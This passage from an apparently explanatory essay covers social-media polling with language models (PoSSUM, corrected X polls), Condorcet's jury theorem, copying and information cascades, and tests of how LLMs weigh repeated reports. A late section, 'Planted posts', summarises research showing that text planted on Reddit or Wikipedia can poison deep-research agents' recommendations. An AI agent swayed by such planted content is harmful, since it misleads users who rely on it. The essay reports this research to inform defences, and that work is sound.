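The model includes this offset when it learns from the sample but not when it predicts the vote. Suppose 60% of a sample supports a candidate whose true national support is 52%. Supporters are then (60 ÷ 52) ÷ (40 ÷ 48) = 1.38 times as likely as opponents to be in the sample, so the correction divides the odds of support by 1.38 everywhere. In a state with 70% support in the sample, the odds fall from 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33 to 1.69, or 63% support.

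This is the same calculation as using an old referendum to correct a new estimate, except that Cerina and Duch took the national figure from FiveThirtyEight, a website that averaged ordinary polls. The polls therefore largely determined the national level, and the posts could mainly add information about differences between states and groups. Cerina and Duch present the method as a way of estimating those differences, and they warn that leaving out the correction to get a new national figure is risky.

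They then compared the estimates with the Republican lead or deficit in each state. The typical error below is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight.

| Source of estimate | People | Average lean | Typical error | Results inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X accounts, GPT-3.5, ten tweets | 4,459 | 5 points to Democrats | 6 points | 65% |
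| X accounts, GPT-3.5, five tweets | 30,154 | 9 points to Democrats | 10 points | 14% |
| X accounts, human raters | 4,293 | 9 points to Democrats | 11 points | 47% |
| Survey of online gig workers | 2,492 | None | 9 points | 84% |
| American National Election Studies (ANES) | 8,280 | None | 3 points | 100% |
| FiveThirtyEight forecast | – | 4 points to Democrats | 5 points | 88% |
| 2016 results plus the national swing | – | 1 point to Republicans | 3 points | – |

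The best X sample came close to FiveThirtyEight's forecast and cost about a cent per person. ANES, an academic survey that costs more than $70 per person, was twice as accurate. Its answers also needed correcting, and the same model reduced their typical error from 17 points to 3.

The simplest method in the table, which shifts every state's 2016 result by the change in the national vote, also beat the X sample. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the method uses the true national change, which nobody knew until after the election. The X sample also contained some information that this method lacks. It explained 22% of the differences between states in how far the Democratic vote moved, and a little over 40% for the Republican vote. FiveThirtyEight explained about 60% for both parties.

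Using seven times as many accounts made the estimate worse. GPT-3.5 had fewer tweets to read for each person, and the larger sample made the model's uncertainty ranges too narrow, so only 14% of the results fell within ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

It is less clear why the human raters did so much worse than GPT-3.5 when most of the accounts were the same. Cerina and Duch think the model interpreted the tweets more accurately. But its training ended in September 2021, so its training data may also have included the result in each state. They accept that exposure to the results probably affected the labels, but doubt that it explains the model's advantage, since the model labelled one account at a time and would have had to adjust individual labels to bring the total closer to the right answer.

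### PoSSUM in 2024

The PoSSUM poll ran during the 2024 US presidential campaign. It used a version of GPT-4o trained on data up to October 2023, before Kamala Harris became the Democratic candidate, so the model could not have learned the result in training. Cerina and Duch (2024) published their first two estimates in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* three weeks before the vote, which answers Gayo-Avello's complaint about predictions made after an election.

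PoSSUM's five polls, run between August and October, each combined the searches, quotas and MRP described earlier. PoSSUM also discarded accounts that gave no location, and asked the model to reject organisations, bots and people outside the United States. The model predicted each remaining person's vote using four different prompts, and PoSSUM used the most common answer.

The final poll, of 1,054 people, gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, DC), missing only Nevada.

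The margins were less accurate. Cerina reports a typical error of 7.3 points in the Republican lead, and only 61% of the results fell within the 90% ranges. Most of the error was in safe states, where MRP's pooling had the largest effect. In the seven closest states the typical error was about 3 points, but the poll put those states in the wrong order.

The estimates leaned towards Harris by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for the ordinary polls that AAPOR reweighted using past vote.

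Cerina also compared PoSSUM with other pollsters in the states each had polled. PoSSUM's typical error was 1.1 points smaller than YouGov's and 0.5 points smaller than the New York Times and Siena's, but 1.4 points larger than Emerson's and 2.2 points larger than AtlasIntel's. Cerina argues that this comparison favours the other pollsters because they could choose states they knew well. But it may also favour PoSSUM, because pollsters mostly work in close states, where PoSSUM's errors were smallest.

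#### Groups and smaller candidates

PoSSUM was much less reliable for some groups of voters. No official count records how each group voted, so Cerina compared the estimates with averages of other polls.

| Group | Move to Republicans since 2020, PoSSUM | Other polls |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 8.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Hispanic voters | 1.1 points | 18.9 points |
| College graduates | 3.5 points | 13.5 points |
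| Aged 45–54 | 2.1 points | 2.3 points |

Cerina suspects that the model misclassified conservative Hispanic people as white because they did not fit a stereotype of Hispanic voters. If so, it inferred ethnicity partly from the opinions the poll was supposed to measure. Weighting would then make the error worse, because the people still classified as Hispanic are more liberal.

The five polls together overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points and Cornel West by 3 points, although hardly anyone voted for either. Kennedy had dropped out and endorsed Trump in August, but his name stayed on the ballot in many states, and the prompts didn't mention the endorsement. The model's training data came from a time when Kennedy was doing well in polls. The searches also named the smaller candidates, so they may have found too many of those candidates' supporters.

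#### How much came from the posts

PoSSUM predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests, but repeating the 2020 winners would have been right in 45, because only six states changed sides between 2020 and 2024. PoSSUM predicted five of those changes and no others.

A slightly better baseline moves every state's 2020 margin by the same amount. PoSSUM estimated that the national margin had moved 2.5 points towards the Republicans. Ordinary national polls, which had Harris about a point ahead on the eve of the vote, implied a move of a little over 3 points. The true figure was 5.9. These baselines can be calculated from the official results:

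| Method | Winners correct | Typical error in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| PoSSUM's final poll | 50 of 51 | 7.3 points |
| 2020 margins, unchanged | 45 of 51 | about 5 points |
| 2020 margins plus PoSSUM's national swing | 50 of 51 | about 3 points |
| 2020 margins plus the swing in national polls | 51 of 51 | slightly under 3 points |

PoSSUM's national figure was useful, but its state estimates did not increase the number of winners predicted correctly, and they more than doubled the error. In the seven closest states, PoSSUM did slightly better than the unchanged 2020 margins, which were typically off by about 4 points there.

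PoSSUM also relied on the 2020 results. One of the four prompts included how the person's state had voted. The quotas and the population table both included 2020 vote, and the statistical model used each state's 2020 result to predict its 2024 one. This is sensible for forecasting, but it means that much of PoSSUM's accuracy did not depend on what people posted.

The national swing towards the Republicans is the result most likely to have come from the posts, but it could have come partly from the model's training, since Trump was already polling well in October 2023. Some people's posts held little information, and the final estimates included answers the model had marked as highly speculative. Cerina acknowledges that GPT-4o might have done as well with a list of demographic traits and no posts. Running the same poll with and without posts would settle this, but it needs a new election,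 because later models may have been trained on the 2024 result.

### Correcting polls that people run on X

X users can post polls that anyone can vote in. These polls record explicit choices, so nobody has to infer the voters' opinions, but the voters are anonymous and self-selected. In August 2024, Elon Musk ran one that drew more than 5 million votes. *X Polls Skew Political Realities of US Presidential Elections* (Grabowicz, 2024) reports that Trump received 73% and Harris 27%.

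*Analyzing Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2024) examined Twitter polls from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. According to Dolan (2024), in *Twitter polls exhibit large pro-Trump bias*, the study covered 1,753 polls, and Trump's support in 2020 was 17 points higher than in traditional polls. Cerina and Duch's Twitter sample from the 2020 campaign leaned about as far towards Biden. People who vote in Twitter polls are evidently quite different from people who post about the candidates, so a correction designed for one group would make the other's results worse.

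Because the voters are anonymous, the companion study *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) used the people who liked or reposted each poll as stand-ins. A regression can then relate each poll's result to these people's traits and predict what a poll with a representative audience would have shown.

Suppose polls whose visible audience is 80% conservative give Trump 78%, and polls whose audience is 60% conservative give him 62%. Trump's share falls by 0.8 points for each one-point drop in the conservative share, so a poll with a 50% conservative audience should give him 54%. If no poll had an audience like that, the 54% estimate assumes that the same linear trend continues beyond the data.

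Dolan reports that the correction reduced the error to 1 or 2 points in the best cases. The researchers already knew the results of both elections when they applied it.

The same team applied the correction during the 2024 campaign. UMass Amherst's *Can public support for US presidential candidates be accurately estimated* (2024), posted on election day, shows Trump averaging 70% to 75% in X polls and about 50% after correction. He won 51% of the votes for the two main candidates, so the correction removed an error of roughly 20 points.

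However, anyone could have guessed 50%, and correcting by party makes that answer hard to avoid. Suppose 95% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats support Trump. If 78% of the people voting in a poll are Republicans, he gets 75%:

0.78 × 95 + 0.22 × 5 = 75

Weighting the two parties equally gives 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 5 = 50. This correction replaces the poll's partisan make-up with the country's, which was already known to be close to even. The X polls would add information only if they showed members of one party changing their minds.

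The election-day post itself raises the coin-flip objection and responds that the corrected line often moved with FiveThirtyEight's forecast and with betting markets, for example when Harris gained after the September debate. But the corrected line and the forecast looked very different in August and September, and the forecast and markets measure the chance of winning rather than vote share. The post calls for more research.

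Weighting also can't remove purchased votes. Dolan quotes Grabowicz as saying that X detects these votes and removes them from the count shown to a poll's author, but leaves them in the public count. UMass Amherst reports that the gap between the two counts closely matched the number of votes the researchers had bought, and that questionable votes were about 50% more common before the 2020 election than after. Grabowicz cautions that only X's own data could confirm that all the questionable votes were purchased.

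### Issues instead of votes

Many of the subjects people ask assistants about never go to a vote. The broadest test on such subjects compares two surveys. For *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*, Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026) asked 822 Twitter users and 1,972 people from a random sample of Americans the same questions in 2022. The Twitter users were younger, better educated, poorer and more liberal on a range of issues.

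The researchers then applied propensity weights based on demographics, political ideology, personality, and technology use. After weighting, the two samples agreed on 25 of 27 political attitudes.

This is encouraging, because a method tuned to predict one election could not have produced agreement on so many questions. How close the agreement was depends on what counts as a difference. If it means a statistically significant one, fairly large gaps could remain. Should the weights reduce the 822 users to an effective sample size of 300, the margin of error for the difference between the samples would be

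1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 300 + 0.25 ÷ 1,972) = 6 points

A 5-point gap would then count as agreement. The benchmark is also a survey and has its own errors. Most of the Twitter interviews probably took place before the random survey began on June 30, so opinions may have changed in between.

The main limitation for an assistant that retrieves posts is that Pollard and colleagues questioned Twitter users directly, including people who rarely post, and all respondents stated their own ideology. The study shows that weighting can make Twitter users resemble the public, but it does not show that weighting can do the same for people who post about a particular subject.

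#### Comparing posts with the same people's answers

*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph et al., 2021) studied 1,129 survey respondents who had supplied their Twitter names. It compared each person's stated position on four subjects with the position that readers inferred from their tweets.

When people said in the survey that they were for or against something, readers of their tweets usually reached the same conclusion. The reverse was less reliable, because on some subjects many people who seemed from their tweets to be on one side had given a different answer in the survey. Some had changed their minds between tweeting and answering. In other cases, the survey question and the tweet were about slightly different things, or the respondent or the reader had made a mistake.

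Alizadeh and colleagues found that language models have similar trouble with general political outlook. Such errors matter far more in a sample of forty people than in a national total, where they can partly cancel out. That may be how PoSSUM got a reasonable total from uncertain labels.

### What the successes have in common

Nearly all the successful corrections concern American presidential elections, which suit these methods unusually well. Researchers know how each state voted last time, and most people vote for the same party again. The census provides detailed population tables. Pollsters publish national estimates almost daily, and Cerina and Duch's correction depends on them. The two serious candidates each get close to half the vote, so a method that errs towards an even split will look accurate. PoSSUM's errors on Kennedy and West suggest it would struggle in a country with five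 or six parties.

Cerina and Duch expect their approach to work on other subjects if enough people post clearly about them, if a model can infer the relevant traits, and if population tables and a rough outside estimate of the answer exist. Those conditions exclude many countries and subjects. Most countries don't publish recent census data in enough detail, and a subject that Americans discuss freely on X may rarely come up among Germans there. People also avoid posting views that others would condemn, and they seldom post about which eggs or razors they prefer.

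Opinion on new issues is even harder to estimate. When a government proposes a new kind of tax, there is no past vote to weight by and no polling average to supply the overall level. Party affiliation also predicts opinion less well, because party leaders may not have taken sides yet. People are also most likely to ask an assistant what others think about these issues, since no survey has been published.

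Elections below the presidential level would be a useful intermediate test. In the 2026 midterms, 35 states elected senators, each with different candidates, so a pollster would need enough posts about every race. Referendums would be better, because they often put a new question to voters and still produce an official count. Before each vote, a researcher could publish a corrected estimate from posts, the uncorrected figure and a simple guess. Twenty or thirty referendums would then show which of the three came closest.

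## Whether the volume of opinion is evidence

Even an accurate corrected estimate measures only how many people hold a view. Suppose 70% of a city's adults believe that closing the main street to cars will slow ambulances. Whether that figure is a reason to expect slower ambulances depends on how they formed that belief. The number of people who have seen an ambulance stuck in traffic, or who want the street closed, is a different kind of evidence.

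### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic argument for trusting a majority. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the modern version. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each person is more likely than not to be right, and each person's chance of being right doesn't depend on whether the others are right, then a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer, and that probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

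Suppose each person is right 55% of the time. In a group of three, the chance that all three are right is 0.55³ = 16.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 40.8%. The majority is therefore right 57.5% of the time. For any odd number of people *n*, each right with probability *p*, the formula is

P(majority correct) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n* ÷ 2

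where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*.

| People voting | Majority correct if each is right 55% of the time | If each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last column shows that when people are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, as they may be when a misconception is common, enlarging the crowd makes it almost certain to be wrong.

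Independence is harder to satisfy than it looks, because people who never speak to each other may still have read the same article or seen the same misleading video, and so tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose people are judging whether photographs are genuine, and each person is right 65% of the time about 80% of the photographs. The other 20% are skilful fakes, which each person judges correctly only 15% of the time. Each person is still right 55% of the time on average. A majority of 101 people will be right about nearly all of the first kind and wrong about nearly all of the fakes, so it will be right about 80% of the time overall, and adding a million more people would not raise that above 80%.

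A majority can even be right less often than its members are on average. If each person is right 85% of the time on 40% of the photographs and 35% of the time on the rest, the average is again 55%, but the majority is right only 40% of the time. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* notes that this possibility is a standard objection to using head counts as evidence in philosophical disputes.

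*Jury Theorems* describes a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions. People's errors look independent only after accounting for everything that influenced them all, such as a fake photograph. But once a misleading influence is taken as given, most people are no longer likely to be right. The entry therefore rejects the conclusion that huge crowds are infallible, and considers it more plausible that larger groups are just more reliable than smaller ones.

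### Twenty reports or one

The effect of copying is easiest to see with odds. Suppose a post saying that a shop has closed is 1.2 times as likely to appear if the shop really has closed as if it hasn't. The post then favours the claim by 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Twenty independent posts of this kind multiply together:

1.2²⁰ = 38

If twenty people independently post in support of a claim, and each post favours it by 1.2 to 1, a reader who started out undecided should be about 97% confident that the claim is true. If one person wrote the first post and the other 19 repeated it without checking, the twenty posts together favour the claim by only 1.2 to 1, and the same reader should be 55% confident.

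Grouping posts by author stops one person from counting twenty times, but it doesn't help when twenty different people post copies of the same thing. The news articles that people link to can also be copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017–2019 for near-identical text. It found a match at another outlet for 18.9% of the articles, and the true share must be higher because the sample left out most of the collection it came from. In 150 matched pairs examined, the most common explanations were that both outlets had printed the same news-agency story or had the same owner. Five newspaper links in a thread may therefore all lead back to one reporter.

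Their detector recognised 92% of reprints that had been cut and lightly edited, but none that a language model had reworded. An assistant can look for other signs of copying, such as a shared link or the same misspelled name in several posts. Shared mistakes are especially informative because people who checked for themselves would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

### Do followers add anything?

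Philosophers have debated this problem as a question about experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice choosing between two experts should side with the one who has more supporters. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Learning that the guru has a thousand followers gives the novice no further evidence about whether the guru is right. The same is true of a rumour heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

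The argument can be written in terms of probabilities. If X and Y both believe a claim, their agreement favours it by

(P(X believes it | true) ÷ P(X believes it | false)) × (P(Y believes it | X does, true) ÷ P(Y believes it | X does, false))

The first part is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. A blind follower always agrees with X, so the second part is 1 ÷ 1 and changes nothing. The second part is also 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.8) if Y adopts 80% of X's beliefs, whether they are true or false. But if Y agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5.

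Y can provide this extra evidence by witnessing the event separately, or by hearing X's reasons and testing them against objections X had not considered. A few people who have done this can outweigh many more who haven't. If twenty people repeat one post in favour of a claim, and five people have each separately found equally strong evidence against it, the odds are 1.2⁵ ÷ 1.2 = 2.1 to 1 against the claim, although its supporters outnumber its opponents four to one.

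Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that followers can add evidence and that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecast. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather but a good deal about which meteorologists are usually right. Their trust is therefore evidence about the meteorologist, and indirectly about tomorrow's weather.

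Suppose well-informed bloggers are right 80% of the time and guessers are right 50% of the time. A reader who thinks a blogger is equally likely to be either should be 65% confident in what the blogger writes. Then a follower who knows the blogger's record repeats the claim. Such followers repeat 90% of what well-informed bloggers write and 30% of what guessers write, so the chance that the blogger is well informed rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. The reader's confidence in the claim rises to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%, although the follower never checked it.

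Goldman's formula gives the same 72.5% if its probabilities include the reader's doubt about the blogger. The follower's support is evidence only because of that doubt. Once the reader knows the blogger's record, followers who rely on the same record add no evidence, however many there are.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, made a broader objection in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it using an exam. Anna gives one answer to a logic problem, while Beth and Chad give another, but Chad copied Beth. Lackey points out that Chad's answer can still count, depending on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement supports her answer. If he copied blindly, it doesn't, but then he isn't thinking rationally and we would have ignored him anyway. Lackey concludes that rational people's opinions can count separately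 even when one depends entirely on another.

Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational. Dawn judges the sex of a chicken by how it moves its head, and millions of other people judge by how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them correctly. Dawn decides a chicken is female, and the others decide it is male. An observer should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions all applied the same test to the same bird.

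He proposes that an extra opinion counts only to the extent that nobody could have predicted it. Once we know one verdict from the strutting method, the rest are certain, so together they count as one opinion. Chad's agreement with Beth counts if he might have looked at her work and rejected it. The rule preserves much of what Lackey wanted and explains why the millions don't outvote Dawn.

The rule that predictable agreement is weak evidence works well for social platforms. When a party's loyal supporters repost its leader's claim about crime figures, their reposts are predictable and so provide almost no evidence about crime. A repost from someone who usually attacks that leader is more informative. An assistant could distinguish the two by looking at an account's earlier posts, but not from like counts alone.

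### Information cascades

Dependence can also arise among people who all reason sensibly. Coady uses economists' work on information cascades to identify what is right in Goldman's argument. A cascade begins when people who decide one after another see the earlier decisions and reasonably ignore their own evidence because those decisions seem to outweigh it. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published one of the first models in 1992.

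Suppose people take turns judging whether a restaurant is good. Each has a private clue that is right two-thirds of the time, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue. If the first two people say "good", a third person whose clue points to "bad" will reason that two clues for "good" outweigh one for "bad", and will also say "good". Everyone after that will say "good" too, whatever their own clue.

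The first two people have a 4/9 chance of both being right, a 1/9 chance of both being wrong, and a 4/9 chance of disagreeing, in which case the process starts again with the next two. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability

(1/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 20%

Even if a million people join in, their unanimous verdict still favours the restaurant by only 4 to 1, the same as two independent clues. If 101 people had instead written down their own clues before seeing anyone else's, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

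Votes and search rankings show people what others thought before they decide, which makes cascades more likely on a forum. But real posters often give reasons, and a reason such as "the fish was raw" adds evidence that "avoid this place" may not, since the latter may only repeat someone else's verdict. An assistant should give more weight to posts that describe what the poster saw, and a single detailed account can justifiably outweigh many bare verdicts.

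People may also agree to protect their reputations. Catonini (2023) models experts with an incentive to agree with what everyone already believes. In the model, sharing information before giving advice makes the experts' advice more informative when the answer was in little doubt to begin with, and less informative otherwise. Opinions formed without sharing information are therefore most valuable on questions that are still open.

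### First-hand reports

Counts are much better evidence when people report something that happened to them. Suppose an average of five people an hour post that they can't log in to a bank's app, and then 60 do in one hour. Random variation would almost never produce such a jump. The 60 people don't have to resemble the bank's customers, since a fault that affects only young men with one brand of phone is still a fault. But they need to have tried the app themselves, because some people post "it's down" after only reading that it is.

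The number of posts alone doesn't show how many customers are affected. If one in 500 affected customers posts, 60 posts mean 30,000 people, but if one in 50 does, they mean 3,000. To estimate how common a problem is, an analyst needs to know how many people could have had it and roughly what share of those affected would report it.

A popular product can look worse than a bad one if complaints aren't divided by the number of units sold. Suppose kettle A gets three times as many complaints as kettle B but has sold nine times as many units. Its complaint rate is a third of kettle B's.

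| | Complaints | Sold | Complaints per 10,000 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle A | 90 | 900,000 | 1 |
| Kettle B | 30 | 100,000 | 3 |

Reports of side effects also need to be compared with how often the symptom would have occurred anyway. If 100,000 people take a new medicine on a day when 5% of them would have had a headache anyway, 5,000 will have one by coincidence. Forty posts about headaches would then be unsurprising, even if all of them were truthful.

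Drug regulators have the same difficulty with reports that patients and doctors send in voluntarily, and often don't know how many people took a medicine. One common solution is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the mix of complaints instead of their number. If 40 of 200 reports about the new medicine mention headaches, compared with 1,000 of 20,000 reports about other medicines, the ratio is

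(40 ÷ 200) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 20,000) = 20% ÷ 5% = 4

A ratio well above 1 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the risk, and it can be misleading if a news story has prompted people to report headaches. An assistant could make the same comparison between complaints about two phones or two airlines, provided it searched for both the same way.

One good report is enough to settle some claims. A clear photograph of a recall notice establishes that the manufacturer recalled the product, even if 500 people say they haven't heard of any recall.

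### Values and policy

Condorcet's theorem applies only when one answer is correct. *Jury Theorems* notes that it is controversial whether values and preferences can be correct, and that the theorems concern good decisions, not people's right to take part in making them. So a policy's popularity may matter a great deal for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

A representative count shows whether residents want the main street closed to cars, because that is a fact about the residents. But whether the closure would be fair to disabled people who need to be driven to the shops is a moral question, and a majority of people who can walk there could easily be wrong about it.

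Whether the council may reasonably go ahead is a separate question. In a democracy, people who have to live with a decision have a claim to influence it, even if some of them are poorly informed. Strong opposition can therefore be a reason to delay the plan, hold a vote or offer a compromise. But democratic procedures usually give each citizen one vote, whereas a platform lets one citizen post forty times. Even a well-corrected sample of posts has no authority to decide the matter, because the people who posted did not agree to take part in a vote and other citizens had no chance to.

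Popular opinion about right and wrong can also reverse. In 1958, Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. Few people would now say that such marriages were wrong in 1958 and became right as opinion changed. The 1958 figure was still good evidence of how hostile the public was, which a couple thinking of marrying, or a politician hoping to repeal a ban, would have needed to know.

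Someone who believes in moral truths could argue that wide agreement on a moral claim is some evidence for it, as with other claims. The argument is plausible if people from very different backgrounds reach the same conclusion. But people take many of their moral views from family, religion or party, so the number of independent judgments is much smaller than the number of people.

### The case for counting

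Critics of counting opinions sometimes underestimate how much ordinary people know. As the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945, much useful knowledge is scattered among people who each know something about their own circumstances. Residents know which corner floods and which crossing frightens their children, and no engineer could learn all of this alone.

Poor individual judgments can produce an accurate estimate when combined. At a livestock fair in 1906, visitors guessed how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Most were not experts, but they had all seen the ox. The statistician Francis Galton examined 787 of their guesses and found that the middle one, 1,207 pounds, was within 1% of the true weight of 1,198 pounds.

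Posts can also be faster than official sources. Researchers at the US Geological Survey tested a system that looked for sudden increases in tweets containing the word for "earthquake" in several languages. In five months of data, it detected 48 earthquakes, about three-quarters of them within two minutes, with only two false alarms. It couldn't measure an earthquake's strength, and it missed thousands of earthquakes, mostly ones that few people felt.

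Finally, posts can reveal things that polls and newspapers miss because nobody has thought to ask. In the spring of 2020, many doctors expected mild cases of COVID-19 to clear up within about two weeks. Patients who were still ill found each other online and compared symptoms, and one of them, the archaeologist Elisa Perego, began using the hashtag #LongCovid in May. Their posts were good evidence that the condition existed, but could not show how common it was.

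Relying on experts doesn't avoid the problem of dependence either. Goldman writes that people in the same field are often influenced by the same colleagues. Ten specialists trained by one professor may be less independent than ten strangers. Dismissing popular opinion in favour of a newspaper may only replace many people's view with one reporter's. Goldman also accepts that numbers may justify siding with an expert when almost all the other experts agree with them and each is somewhat independent.

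This is a strong case for reading the posts and for counting some of them. But in all of these examples, people contributed something they had seen, felt or judged for themselves. The examples don't justify counting people who repeat claims they can't check about crime figures or vaccine ingredients.

### How models respond to repetition

An assistant must distinguish independent reports from copies as it reads, and the evidence suggests many models do this badly. Metales and colleagues gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not know the answers from training. Each claim appeared in one or more short reports from invented news outlets, and the model had to say whether the claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

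| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Ten identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies of a report made the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, far more likely to accept a claim, even with a note saying that all the copies came from one wire story. Ten copies had less effect than three, so the effect did not simply grow with the number of copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently followed the note, but without the note, it accepted the claim every time it was given three differently worded reports. This is a serious weakness because one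 report can easily be reworded to look like several.

The names of the outlets mattered too. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims. The experiment did not include social media posts, but if models treat usernames the same way, twenty accounts posting identical text would be more persuasive than one account posting it twenty times.

The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as expected, because the reports were their only source of information. A model with relevant knowledge was harder to persuade. Three copies of a claim that contradicted a well-known fact convinced phi4 24% of the time. Repetition is therefore most dangerous for new or obscure subjects, which are also the ones people need to look up. All four models are older than those behind today's leading assistants, and newer ones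 may do better.

Repetition can also override a model's preference for reliable sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, places and organisations, and attributed each to an invented source. They measured how far the attribution changed the model's answer. If a model gave statement A a 50% chance without sources and 70% when A came from a government office and B from a social media user, its preference for the government office was 20 percentage points.

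Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating a statement from a less credible source could reverse that preference. Every model tended to favour social media users with more followers, which may reinforce the advantage large accounts already have in search results. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

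*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most of the models it tested were sensitive to some forms of shared sourcing. But the models also weighted messages by their stated source, even when nothing confirmed it. They were more likely to adopt an error if they already found the wrong answer plausible, so a common misconception may need less repetition to mislead them than an unfamiliar falsehood.

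#### Removing the copies

One remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this on 2,976 artificial problems in which each report was right 65% of the time and the correct probability could be calculated exactly. If a claim starts out equally likely to be true or false, one report supporting it raises its probability to 65%, and two independent reports supporting it raise it to 78%. If the second report copies the first, the probability should stay at 65%. The value of the instruction depended on how the model behaved without it, and following the rule more closely did not always bring the answer closer to the correct probability.

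A second remedy is to remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, then showed the models only one report from each group of copies. Without this step, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the copies were ordinary, 14% when a language model had reworded them, and 34% when the reworded copies also contained invented details. The two models tested also accepted fewer true claims, by 2.4 and 10 points. The method used to find reworded copies recognised only 17% of cases in which real journalists had based an article on someone else's, so it would miss much ordinary copying.

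Developers can also rank documents by the reliability of their source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that standard systems rank documents only by how closely they match the query. In its test on 120 health documents, the system retrieved fewer misleading ones when it also considered reliability. This is easier for medical advice than for opinions, since residents' complaints about traffic don't come with reliability scores. Filtering out residents with low scores would also be a mistake if the question is what residents think.

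#### Planted posts

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that a short text planted on a single, frequently retrieved page could change what AI research agents recommended to users. The pages came from sites that anyone can edit or post on, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The researchers altered the pages only within their own test system. The automatic checks they tried did not reliably detect the planted text.

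In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang says models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same. Schuster and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but their models had to choose between two contradictory statements with clearly labelled sources. An agent looking for a good restaurant may find no official source that contradicts a planted recommendation. Reddit told 404 Media that it has systems to detect and remove manipulated content.

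Removing duplicates would not stop an attack that uses a single post. An assistant can reduce the risk by requiring independent support before it recommends anything and by telling the user when a recommendation depends on one anonymous comment.

### Weights for people and weights for truth

Someone who wants to know whether a claim is true needs entirely different weights from a pollster's. If people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best method gives each person a weight of

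log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the person's chance of being right. A traffic engineer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of log(9) = 2.2, and a resident who is right 55% of the time gets log(1.22) = 0.2. The engineer therefore counts as much as 11 residents. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and anyone who has merely copied another person should be left out.

Unlike the pollster's formula, this one includes accuracy but not age or sex. Demographic weighting can help show who holds a view, but it doesn't make the number of believers evidence that the view is true. Suppose the one older woman in the forty-account sample, whose weight was 9.8, believes the street closure will slow down ambulances because she read it in a leaflet. Her weight may improve the estimate of how many residents believe this, and the council might respond by publishing the ambulance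 service's own figures. But the weight provides no further evidence about ambulances, since her belief still comes from one leaflet.

Weighting can still help answer a factual question if it is about the people themselves. If older residents rarely post but are more likely to have waited a long time for an ambulance, an unweighted count of first-hand reports will make long waits look rarer than they are. Weighting the reports by age would give a better estimate, provided that people with and without long waits are equally likely to post.

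## What the assistant should say, and how to test it

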